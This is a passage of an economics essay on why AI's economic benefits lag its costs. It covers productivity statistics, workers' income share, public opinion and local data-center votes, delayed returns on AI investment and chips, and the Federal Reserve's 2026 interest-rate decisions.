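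He divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive because they are paying people to work out how to use AI and have gained little from it so far. Most have not used it on a large scale. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. If that tenth produced a tenth of output and had become 5% more productive, the national gain would be 0.5%, which matches his total.

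Furman is nonetheless optimistic about the next few years. He thinks firms use only a small part of what existing models can do, so productivity could keep rising even if the models stopped improving. He expects growth in output per hour to increase from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, far short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. His forecast is harder to defend than his estimate of the past, because it depends on the other 90% of firms learning what the first 10% learned.

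### Construction, hiring and the mix of jobs

Building data centers can raise productivity figures before anyone benefits from using AI. When a cloud company orders a data center, electricians, engineers and equipment makers get more work. At first they meet the demand by working existing crews and machines harder, so output per hour rises. Philip Jefferson, the vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said in November that the buildout was already raising demand and inflation, and that better productivity might lower inflation later, though he gave no date (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). Furman likewise thinks that AI still affects the US economy mainly through demand.

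A finished data center counts as capital and needs few staff. In *Artificial intelligence structural shifts and monetary policy*, Brainard (2025) argues that a boom concentrated in such a capital-heavy industry helps explain why the US economy has grown while adding so few jobs. She also argues that the boom draws investment away from other industries, which could slow their productivity growth.

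Weak hiring may also reflect a shortage of workers. Barr (2026) notes in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that job creation was close to zero in 2025, but so was growth in the labor force. If a restaurant can't find a tenth waiter and serves the same customers with nine, its output per hour rises without any AI.

BLS may also be missing some workers. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* explains that many employers include unauthorized immigrants in the total headcount they report to BLS but leave them out of their reports to state unemployment insurance offices, which require names and Social Security numbers. BLS uses the state reports once a year to correct its job estimates, as it did in the February revision that Brynjolfsson cited. If the state reports omitted more of these workers in 2025 than in 2024, recorded hours would grow more slowly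 than actual hours, while output would still include what they produced. Missing an extra 0.5% of hours would add about 0.5 percentage points to measured productivity growth for the year, as much as Furman credits to AI since 2019.

Finally, average productivity can rise because the mix of jobs changes. Suppose an economy has 10 hours of work in data services, each producing $200, and 90 hours in restaurants, each producing $50. The average is $65 an hour. If two hours move from restaurants to data services, the average rises almost 5%, to $68, although neither industry has become more productive. The last quarter with productivity growth above 4.9% was in 2020, when the pandemic had put millions of low-paid service employees out of work.

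### Have the industries that use AI most sped up?

If AI were driving the rise in national productivity, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use AI most. Soto and colleagues sorted US industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which consists of information, finance, and professional and business services, than in the other two. But that group was already growing faster before generative AI existed, and the trend in each group has been fairly steady over time.

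Li compared each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 with its contribution between 2006 and 2019. Professional services, one of the four industries where AI use is highest, had the largest increase of any industry. The contributions of the other three (information, finance and education) did not increase.

More recent data for the information industry look better. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. But growth in the industry has averaged 7.7% a year since 2010, so only six points of the latest increase are unusual. If information produces about 5% of US output, those six points would add 0.3 percentage points to national growth. The industry also includes data centers, which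 need few workers, so some of the increase probably comes from adding servers.

The output of American information and communication firms has risen while their employment has fallen, and Stephen Brown of Capital Economics infers from this that AI is making a large contribution. Mihov instead attributes layoffs at technology companies to excessive hiring during and after the pandemic. Brown accepts this for the earlier cuts, but notes that the cuts continued while the industry boomed. Brown's explanation is probably the better one for programming, where the effects of AI are easiest to see, but we can't infer much about the rest of the economy from either explanation.

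In the UK, productivity growth has not sped up more in the industries most exposed to AI than in others. McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* compared each industry's productivity growth over the year to the third quarter of 2025 with its trend before the pandemic, and found no meaningful relationship between the change in growth and exposure to AI. Shops, wholesalers and business support services such as cleaning and temporary staffing contributed most of the growth. Productivity in information and communication grew by 4.6%, less than its earlier trend of 6.5%.

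British figures are even less certain than American ones. Official statistics showed total output per hour rising by 1.1% over that year, while experimental figures based on payroll records showed a rise of 3.0%. One quarter later, the annual change was −0.5% by the official flash estimate and 1.6% by the experimental figures. An AI effect of half a percentage point would be undetectable when the two measures differ by about two percentage points.

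AI used in one industry can also raise measured productivity in another. If AI lets a law firm halve its fees and the price index misses the cut, the saving shows up as higher productivity at a retailer that hires the firm. The lack of a clear pattern across industries therefore casts doubt on a large effect from AI, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

### What would count as evidence

A rough calculation shows how long the national figures would take to reveal an effect. Over the year to mid-2026, the San Francisco Fed's quarterly growth rates for output per hour typically differed from their average by about two percentage points. If each quarter's deviation is independent of the others, the average of n quarters has an uncertainty of about

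2 / √n

A one-point rise is twice as large as this uncertainty when n is 16, or after four years of data. The rise that Li reports had lasted more than three years by mid-2026, so it is close to passing this test. The test is slightly too easy, because economists chose early 2023 as the starting point after seeing what followed. An AI contribution of half a point a year would take 64 quarters, or 16 years, to pass the same test, which can't show that AI was the cause however many quarters it covers.

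Comparing industries could give an answer sooner. Suppose AI adds one point a year to national growth, and all of it comes from the half of the economy that uses AI most. Growth in that half must rise by two points relative to the other half. If the gap between them normally varies by three points from quarter to quarter, nine quarters would be enough to detect the change. Nine quarters starting in early 2026 would end in early 2028, and economists would then have to wait for the annual revisions.

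Such a gap would be convincing only if it widened relative to the industries' trends before 2023 and remained after adjusting for equipment and utilization. It should also be larger where people use AI more. Economists can check this by comparing the same industry in different states, which removes the effect of industry-wide changes. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, a study published by BEA, makes this kind of comparison. But its economic data end in 2024 and its data on AI use begin in 2025, so it is better suited to showing which places were doing well before they reported heavy AI use than how AI affected them.

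The building boom will provide another test when it slows. If the recent productivity growth came mainly from construction and busy workers, it should fade with the spending. If firms have learned to use AI well, it should continue for a while, as it did after the dot-com crash, when firms cut their spending on computers.

### Workers' share of the gains

Labor's share of business output has fallen while productivity has risen. It was 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, then a record low, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, and it fell to 52.7% in the third. By a broader measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all the income that people and companies earned from producing GDP in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will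 be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

Labor's share falls when businesses' prices rise faster than their labor cost per unit of output. Hourly pay and benefits rose by 4.2% over the year to the third quarter and output per hour by 2.4%, so the labor cost of each unit rose by 1.8%. Any increase in businesses' prices above 1.8% went to someone other than workers. The split was most uneven at nonfinancial corporations, where output per hour rose by 5.0%, labor cost per unit fell by 0.8%, and profit per unit rose by 18.7%.

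AI could be contributing to this in two ways. It may be doing work that employers used to pay people for, in which case the shift could last. Or the rush to build data centers may be creating shortages that let suppliers charge more. Carollo and colleagues report that prices have climbed for memory chips and other goods that data centers need. Profits from these shortages should shrink once supply catches up with demand.

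Small changes in the share can have a large effect on workers' pay. With the share at 52.7%, a fall of about half a percentage point a year would lower average pay growth by one point, cancelling the pay gains from the extra point of productivity growth that Furman expects. The share fell by 0.2 points in the third quarter alone.

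## How delay affects public opinion of AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September poll of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. This may be because AI's drawbacks have arrived before most of its benefits. If so, opinion should improve once the benefits come, but by then voters may have blocked uses of AI that would have made most of them better off.

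### Early costs and late benefits

When AI harms people early on, they usually know it. A family near a new data center hears the construction and may pay more for electricity. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who can picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He worries most that AI will eliminate jobs, including his own.

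The benefits are harder to notice. If AI cut the price of everything a household buys by 0.5%, a household that spends $60,000 a year would save $300. But the saving would be spread over hundreds of purchases and hard to distinguish from ordinary price changes. An extra $5 a month for electricity adds up to only $60 a year, but it appears on a single bill, and the household can blame a data center for it. Patients who get a new heart drug in 2035 may never learn that AI helped to discover it.

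The political scientist Adam Przeworski described a similar problem in *The political dynamics of economic reform*, a chapter of a 1991 book. He argued that freeing prices, opening markets to competition and cutting public spending necessarily cause a temporary fall in consumption, which makes such reforms politically risky. Voters may abandon a good reform while its effects are at their worst. Some put up with hard times if they believe things will improve, but they have to trust whoever promises the improvement.

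AI differs from these reforms because no government introduced it as a policy. Voters can accept or reject only parts of it, such as a local data center or a law on self-driving trucks.

### Why a majority can reject a change that would help it

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* that even patient, well-informed voters may reject a beneficial change just because some of them don't know whether they will benefit.

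Their example can be applied to AI and put in dollars. A town of 100 workers votes on whether to let employers use AI without restrictions. The 40 tradespeople know that they would each gain $3,000 a year. Of the 60 office workers, 20 would each gain $3,000 and 40 would each lose $3,000, but none of them knows which group they would be in. The town would gain $60,000 a year overall, and 60 workers would be better off. But office workers would lose an average of $1,000 each, so all 60 vote no and the proposal fails. If they had known who would gain, it would have passed by 60 votes to 40.

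The example assumes that people care only about their average gain. Most people also dislike risk, which would make the office workers even more opposed.

Delay can defeat the proposal even when most office workers would win. Suppose 35 of them would gain $3,000 a year and 25 would lose $3,000 a year. If the gains and losses both started immediately, each worker could expect to gain $500 a year and would vote yes. But if the losses start immediately and the gains start three years later, the winners gain $735,000 in total over the first ten years while the losers lose $750,000. Each worker can then expect to lose $250 over the decade, and would vote no if they looked no further ahead.

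Voters can also make the opposite mistake. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, 10 workers are sure to win. Among the other 90 workers, 20 would gain $4,500 each and 70 would lose about $1,000 each. Their average gain is roughly $200, so everyone votes yes, and 70 of the 100 then regret it.

If people vote for a change by mistake, they find out how they have fared and can vote to reverse it, but a mistaken rejection can last because nobody learns how they would have fared. Fernandez and Rodrik think this helps explain why businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey were unenthusiastic about freer trade before authoritarian governments imposed it, and became its strongest defenders afterwards.

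Both halves of this argument are weaker for AI. A town that restricts AI can still learn from towns that don't, and a vote to allow AI may be hard to reverse once employers have closed departments and reorganized around it.

Compensation could solve the problem in principle. In the first example, a tax of $2,000 on each of the 60 winners would raise $120,000, enough to repay all 40 losers in full. Everyone would then have a reason to vote yes. But voters would have to believe that the payments would come, and in the AP-NORC poll 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. If the gains are delayed, they also can't be taxed in time to help the first losers.

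Korinek and colleagues calculate that in their extreme scenario for 2030, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep the income of office and professional workers where it would have been without AI, and the rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off. The transfer would be about the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. No country has paid compensation on that scale for technological change.

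### The votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including 5 full bans and 12 partial ones, and rejected 13 that favored data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for new developments.

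*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were concerned about energy bills and land use. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also mentions pollution. These problems are local and come early, as the delay explanation would predict.

But many of these votes would probably have gone the same way if AI's benefits had already arrived. Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, who rejected four rezoning measures, can use the same chatbots whether the servers are in Wilmington or in Texas. They can refuse a data center and avoid its local drawbacks while giving up almost none of AI's benefits. People object to airports near their homes for much the same reason, even though the benefits of air travel are not delayed.

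The votes also aren't representative of the country. Residents and officials tend to put such measures on the ballot where data centers are already controversial, and 21 of the 40 votes for limits were in Ohio.

In a national Politico poll, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of respondents supported a new data center in their area and 28% opposed it when the question mentioned no cost. Support fell to 23% if the data center would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Asked for their biggest concern, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses.

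These answers suggest that some opponents would accept a data center that did not raise their bills. Voters in Perry, Ohio, set conditions on very large data centers instead of banning them. They required developers to give the community financial guarantees in return for certain tax incentives.

### What people expect from AI

Low expectations of AI don't seem to explain why Americans are wary of it. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about eight tasks, from writing business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent expected AI to do six of them as well as a skilled professional by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. The median respondent also thought someone who lost a job to AI would need about eight months to find work in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal job search.

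Because the survey did not ask about GDP or wages, Korinek and colleagues estimated them by putting each person's answers into their model, for the 3,259 people who had answered every question. The median result for 2030 was a GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and an average wage only 2.6% higher. If the typical respondent is right about the technology, and the model is right about the economy, AI will raise pay by less than a third as much as output.

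People forecast lower growth when researchers ask about it directly than when a model calculates it from their answers about AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median member of the public expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, as did the median economist and the median employee of an AI company. The answers in Korinek and colleagues' survey implied growth of 5.3% over the year to 2030. People may not connect what they think AI will do with national growth, or they may expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

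People also expect AI to affect other people's work more than their own. Workers in cognitive occupations thought AI would be able to do 27% of their own work by 2030, but their answers about the eight tasks implied that it would be able to do 71% of such work in general. Employees likewise expect AI to add jobs at their own firms, while executives expect it to cut them. In a YouGov poll (2026), more Americans expected AI to hurt the economy than to help it, but they were split on its effect on their own lives. Fernandez and Rodrik's explanation depends on people fearing that they will be among the losers, so it applies less well to those who think their own jobs are safe.

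### Blame during the dip, credit afterwards

The productivity J-curve could lead voters to underrate AI at first and overrate it later. Someone who judged the redesign in the earlier example by the firm's measured productivity would call it a failure in the second year and a success in the third, although the firm's true TFP never changed.

Politicians could benefit or suffer in the same way. If firms spend one president's term reorganizing around AI and the next using what they built, voters may blame the first president for weak growth and reward the second for a recovery that began earlier. People may already be giving AI too much credit, since the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly started before generative AI spread.

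People can also mistake slow economic change for slow technical progress. In August 2026, only 24% of the adults in Korinek and colleagues' survey thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product as well as a professional, and 27% thought it never would. By then, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Maintaining a product takes more than writing code, so some doubt was reasonable, but it is hard to defend the view that AI will never be able to do it.

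The survey doesn't show that weak economic figures caused these doubts. Few people follow productivity statistics, and most probably judge AI by what they see at work. Most adults think AI is developing too fast, so they don't seem to believe that progress has stalled. Believing that it has may matter more among officials, who do read the statistics. An official who takes flat productivity as a sign that AI has stopped improving may put off planning for displaced workers until layoffs have begun.

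### Would faster benefits change people's minds?

Late benefits may not be the main reason people dislike AI, because people who already benefit from it worry too. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that among Claude users, those whose work AI had sped up the most were more concerned about losing their jobs to it. A worker who finishes a day's work in an hour can see that the employer might need fewer workers, so faster benefits would make these people worry more.

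Most polls ask what people expect from AI, not whether they have benefited. A Pew survey that came closer to asking about benefits found that 30% of Americans thought AI made them more productive and 28% thought it helped them be better informed, according to Techyes' *Pew research ai chatbot usage advancing too quickly*. But wider use has not made the public more favorable. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that more Americans were using AI, while a growing number thought it did more harm than good in their daily lives. In June, 52% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about AI, up slightly from 50% a year earlier, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

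These trends don't rule out the delay explanation, because the costs grew over the same period and people can use AI without benefiting from it. But they suggest that people also have other objections, and loss of control is one of the most common. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said so of promoting innovation. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters in a separate Fox News poll lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a figure that has barely changed since 2023. Someone who fears that nobody can control advanced AI won't feel safer because it has raised GDP, and may feel less safe if the gains come from giving AI more freedom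 to act.

Many people also doubt that they will get a fair share of AI's gains, and labor's falling share of income gives them some reason to. In a May 2026 poll, 64% thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone, according to AllMind's *Most Americans say AI development is moving too fast*. Just Capital found that the share of Americans who were optimistic about AI's effect on economic growth rose from 47% in fall 2025 to 59% in summer 2026. Pew's measure of concern did not fall over roughly the same period, so this optimism seems to have done little to reassure people.

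Party differences also suggest that delay is only part of the explanation. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, although both groups have waited equally long for its benefits. The gap was much smaller in the YouGov poll, at 71% and 66%, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Pollsters could test the delay explanation more directly by telling some randomly chosen respondents that economists expect most of AI's benefits within two years, and telling the rest that economists expect them within fifteen. If both groups were equally wary of AI, late benefits would be a poor explanation for public opposition. A second experiment could vary who would receive the gains and who would control the AI, to test whether those concerns matter more than the delay.

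## How delay affects investment and interest rates

Companies that invest in AI have to pay much of the cost before they know how well it will work. The longer the benefits take to appear, the more likely managers are to give up on a good project, and the more likely investors are to lose money on a technology that eventually succeeds. Central banks have to set interest rates without knowing how much the economy will soon be able to produce.

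### A good project that fails a two-year test

Suppose an insurer redesigns its claims department around AI. The redesign costs $1 million a year for two years, mostly in training and lost output, and then saves $500,000 a year for ten years. In total, the insurer spends $2 million and gets back $5 million. But money received later is worth less, because the insurer could have invested elsewhere in the meantime. If it could have earned 10% a year, the savings are worth $2.54 million today and the costs $1.74 million, so the project is worth about $800,000.

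A manager who has to show results within two years would reject the insurer's project. By then the insurer has spent $2 million and saved nothing, and it won't break even until the end of the sixth year. The manager might instead buy AI subscriptions that cost $200,000 a year and save $250,000 of staff time a year. The subscriptions easily show results within two years, but their net savings over the same twelve years are worth only about $340,000 today.

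Accounting rules add to the problem. If the insurer buys $3 million of servers, it can spread the cost over, say, five years, which lowers each year's profit by $600,000. If it spends $3 million on training, this year's profit falls by the full amount. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit therefore has a reason to buy the servers and skimp on the training, even if the servers are of little use without it.

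Many firms may be making this choice, since the typical AI budget in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues would pay for subscriptions but not much reorganization.

Caution can also be sensible. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models an economy that can't undo its decision to adopt a new technology. In the model, if the technology is as likely to lower productivity as to raise it, the best policy is to try it on a small scale first, even if switching costs nothing. But a trial teaches a firm about reorganization only if the firm reorganizes some work during it. An insurer that gives ten employees a chatbot and leaves their work unchanged will learn only what AI is worth without reorganization.

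### Right about the technology, wrong about the date

Investors can be right about a technology and still lose most of their money. The NASDAQ share index, which contains many technology companies, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and was back at its 1996 level by October 2002. Productivity growth then rose, as optimists had hoped. The three-year average of TFP growth that Pástor and Veronesi report went from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004. Someone who bought at the peak, expecting the internet to raise productivity, had lost about three quarters of their investment by October 2002. With a return of 10% a year, they would need more than 14 years to recover the loss.

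In *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999) give one reason why share prices may not rise as soon as a major invention appears. The companies that will profit most from it are often still private or don't exist yet. The stock market consists mainly of older companies, some of which will cling to their old methods. Share prices therefore fall first and recover when the new companies go public.

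Suppose the only listed company makes typewriters and is worth $100 million. Investors learn that a private startup has invented a word processor, and the typewriter company's value drops to $40 million. If the startup is worth $80 million, the two companies together are worth more than before. But the stock market has lost 60%, and so has someone who bought shares because they believed in office technology.

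The market value of US companies fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974, stayed there for about ten years, and reached 132% by 1996, as Jovanovic (2000) reports in *Technology and the Stock Market*. Companies that were already on the major exchanges in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. The rest came from companies that joined later, such as Microsoft, which went public in 1986.

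Many people blame the crash of the 1970s on oil prices instead. Jovanovic replies that oil was too small a part of companies' costs, and that shares in industries that used a lot of oil did no worse than others. The shares that fell most were in industries that relied heavily on information technology. But Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000) acknowledge in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* that the theory assumes investors foresaw the computer revolution by early 1973. That is a lot to assume, because Intel had only just developed its second computer chip.

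AI fits the pattern only partly. Anthropic did not go public until November 2026, and OpenAI is still private. But Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, which are among the biggest investors in the boom, were already among the largest listed companies before it began, so the stock market could rise before newcomers went public.

### How success can cause a crash

Greenwood and Jovanovic interpreted the high share prices of the late 1990s as a forecast of faster growth in profits and productivity. Productivity grew quickly for several more years, but share prices collapsed. Pástor and Veronesi explain how this could happen even when investors are rational and the technology succeeds.

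In one model, nobody knows how much a new technology will raise productivity, and a few small companies use it while everyone else watches. Uncertainty makes the small companies' shares more valuable at this stage. Suppose a company will grow for ten years at either 0% or 20% a year, with equal chances. A $100 investment would become either $100 or $619, an average of about $360. Steady growth of 10% a year would turn it into only $259. Investors who own many other shares can tolerate the risk.

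Investors find the risk harder to tolerate once the whole economy is likely to adopt the technology, because bad news about it would then hurt their other shares too. They therefore pay less for anything exposed to it. Good news about the technology raises expected profits, but it also adds to this risk by making adoption more likely. Early on, the higher profits usually outweigh the added risk and share prices rise, but later the risk matters more and prices fall.

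The model shows how sharply the effect of uncertainty can reverse. Let σ be the uncertainty about the productivity gain, and let A be a number that grows with the time left for the gain to build up. If the economy decides not to adopt the technology, uncertainty adds

u = ½A²σ²

to the logarithm of the share price. If the economy adopts it, uncertainty instead adds

(1 − 2γ) × u

where γ (gamma) measures how much investors dislike risk. In the main simulation γ is 4, so the effect changes from u to −7u. If u is 0.1, uncertainty raises the share price by about 11% without adoption and cuts it by about 50% with adoption.

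When Pástor and Veronesi simulated a technology that takes six years to be adopted, the market value of the new companies rose fivefold on average and then fell by half. The dot-com crash was deeper, but the NASDAQ became more sensitive to the rest of the market, as the model predicts for a technology on which the whole economy has come to depend. In 1997, the NASDAQ typically fell by about 1% when other shares fell by 1%. By mid-2002, it typically fell by about 2%. Pástor and Veronesi found a similar pattern in American railroad shares in the 1850s.

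The test is not very strict, because the date when the economy adopted the internet is inferred partly from the same share prices. Overexcitement may also have caused much of the boom. But both explanations imply that a crash in AI shares would be poor evidence that AI had failed.

In the model, investors can't simply sell before the crash because, unlike historians, they don't know which technologies will succeed. In the main simulation, the economy adopts only about 2% of new technologies, and share prices rise and collapse in this way only for those.

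Investors who could wait sometimes did very well. Jovanovic found that companies that went public in the 1920s were worth nearly $1.5 trillion by 1998, far more than those from any earlier decade, despite the crash of 1929. But few people can wait seventy years, and those who had bought shares with borrowed money often could not keep them.

### Chips that expire before the gains arrive

Waiting may be harder for investors in AI than it was for investors in railroads. Track lasts for decades, and a bankrupt railroad can still carry freight for its next owner. AI chips may wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while customers may take a decade to reorganize their work in the ways that make the chips valuable to them.

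Suppose a cloud company spends $100 million on chips that last five years and rents them to firms that are reorganizing around AI. The table compares its income after running costs, in millions of dollars, when its customers are ready on schedule and when they are a year late.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Value today at 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
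| Customers on time | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 50 | 117 |
| Customers a year late | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 83 |

A one-year delay turns a gain of $17 million into a loss of $17 million, even though customers eventually pay the same amount per year. If the chips lasted ten years and kept earning $50 million a year, they would be worth about $200 million today even with the delay. A rival that bought new chips at the start of year six could earn $50 million in its first year, unless competition had pushed rents down. An early investor can therefore lose money even if a later one profits from the same demand.

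Some of the spending goes to buildings and power connections, which last much longer than chips. Old chips may also stay useful for longer than expected. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year, so a chip can do more work as it ages. But newer chips benefit from the same algorithms, so competition from them may still reduce what an old chip earns.

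Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 as a whole. If all of that went into assets that last five years, the companies would need to earn about $190 billion a year from them, after running costs, to make a 10% return. The actual amount needed is lower, because some of the assets last longer and some have nothing to do with AI. But another year of similar spending would add a similar amount to what they need to earn each year.

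### Is revenue growing fast enough?

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI does not disclose how it calculates the annualized figure.

The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives the operating loss as $13.5 billion. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, which may explain the difference.

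OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Forlini. At that rate it could continue for almost three years without new money. It has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target. If its customers needed until 2032 to reorganize, OpenAI could run out of cash before then, even if it is right about AI.

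Some of OpenAI's trouble is unrelated to delay. Early users disliked parts of its new model, and rivals have taken customers. Investors may be losing confidence in OpenAI more than in AI as a whole. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, and on December 4 its shares were 45% above their initial price.

They can also argue that revenue is growing quickly enough overall. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost triple that of a year earlier, and its annualized revenue from businesses doubled during the quarter. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon reported strong demand for AI in October, as Chittum (2026) notes in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. If revenue of $10 billion a quarter tripled every year for three more years, it would reach $270 billion a quarter, though few companies have grown that fast from such a size.

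Investors can earn money from AI before its customers benefit, as long as those customers keep paying. An insurer in the middle of a redesign pays for AI every month, even though its savings are years away. If the insurer's managers cancel the redesign after two years, the owners of the chips lose that income. Impatient customers could therefore cause losses for investors who were willing to wait.

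Investors have already shown some impatience. On July 23, 2026, shares of the seven largest US technology companies all fell, and the companies together lost about $800 billion in value, Feng reports. Alphabet and Tesla announced that day that their revenue had grown strongly but their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, had turned negative. In October, Amazon's shares dropped because of its spending on AI, even though its cloud business was growing, according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026).

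Rising revenue and negative cash flow are normal in the early years of both a bad investment and a good one whose returns come late, so investors had to rely almost entirely on their beliefs about the future.

### Greenspan's bet

Central banks care about productivity because it affects how fast the economy can grow without raising inflation. If output per hour is growing faster than policymakers think, the labor cost of each unit of output is lower than they expect, and firms have less reason to raise prices.

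In 1996 US unemployment was low, and some policymakers at the Federal Reserve (the Fed) wanted to raise interest rates before inflation picked up. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, suspected that the official figures understated productivity growth. Companies were making higher profits although they had barely raised their prices, which was hard to explain unless their workers were producing more. From then until mid-1999, the Fed raised rates only once, by a quarter of a percentage point. Unemployment fell to about 4% by 2000 while inflation stayed fairly low, and later data confirmed that productivity growth had sped up.

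Kevin Warsh, who first led a rate-setting meeting as Fed chairman in June 2026, made a similar argument before taking office, saying that AI could be a powerful force for lower inflation (Schmedders, 2026, *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*). If AI lets the economy produce more, the economy can grow faster without inflation rising, and the Fed could lower rates.

Greenspan was betting on productivity gains that he thought firms had already made and statisticians had missed. Such gains can hold down prices immediately. Warsh's argument depends more on future gains, and a gain that arrives in 2030 can't hold down prices in 2026. Greenspan also used his argument to avoid raising rates, which is less risky than cutting them when inflation is already high. Inflation by the Fed's preferred measure was probably about 3.6% in the year to August 2026, well above the 2% target, according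 to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026).

The slow rise in labor costs per unit of output is one piece of evidence for Warsh. Mutikani notes that it strengthened the view that the labor market was not causing inflation. But in the 1990s, low inflation suggested that Greenspan was right, and Warsh lacks that evidence.

### AI and interest rates in 2026

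AI investment has so far pushed prices up, including for consumers. Competition for the same chips and components has made consumer electronics more expensive. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. In *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, Levin (2026) objects that Warsh's argument is a bet on the long run, while AI is adding to inflation now. *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Warsh himself linked the investment surge to inflation pressure in October.

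Optimism can add to inflation too. People who expect to be richer in ten years may save less and spend more today, before output has risen. Jovanovic thinks American households did this in the 1970s because they expected gains from computers.

Even if Warsh is right that AI will lower inflation, interest rates may not fall. Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, pointed out in November that permanently faster productivity growth could make firms want to invest and borrow more, which would push rates up. If a firm expects a new project to earn 8% instead of 5%, it will be willing to borrow at a higher rate.

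Under Warsh, Fed policymakers voted unanimously on September 16 to raise rates by a quarter point, to between 3.75% and 4%. It was the first increase in three years, and they expected no cuts through 2027, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*. In his statement that day, Warsh called productivity growth strong but said inflation had been too high for too long. The Fed left rates unchanged in October. By December 8, investors expected another quarter-point increase the next day and thought a further one in January was more likely than not, according to Mutikani.

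These decisions are an imperfect test of Warsh's theory because AI is only one cause of the inflation. CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026) also cites the war with Iran. But the Fed has not cut rates in anticipation of AI's benefits. Mihov, the INSEAD economist, told Yicai in July that doing so would be too optimistic, since the AI miracle had not happened.

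Warsh has also begun to talk more about the risks. In November he said AI might keep growth well above its long-run average by speeding up innovation. But he warned that returns on AI investment could disappoint, and that a fall in share prices could then slow the economy and raise unemployment. If that happened, the Fed might cut rates because AI's benefits were late.

Higher rates most reduce the value of projects whose benefits are furthest away. The insurer's redesign is worth about $1.1 million today if the insurer requires a return of 8%, and $800,000 at 10%. If the savings started four years later, the redesign would be worth about $330,000 at 8% and nothing at 10%. The Fed's September increase was only a quarter of a percentage point, an eighth of the gap between those two rates, so it probably stopped few projects. A long series of increases could stop many more, and the boom in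 data centers would then have delayed some of the reorganization that the data centers' owners are counting on.

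## How delay affects arguments for racing

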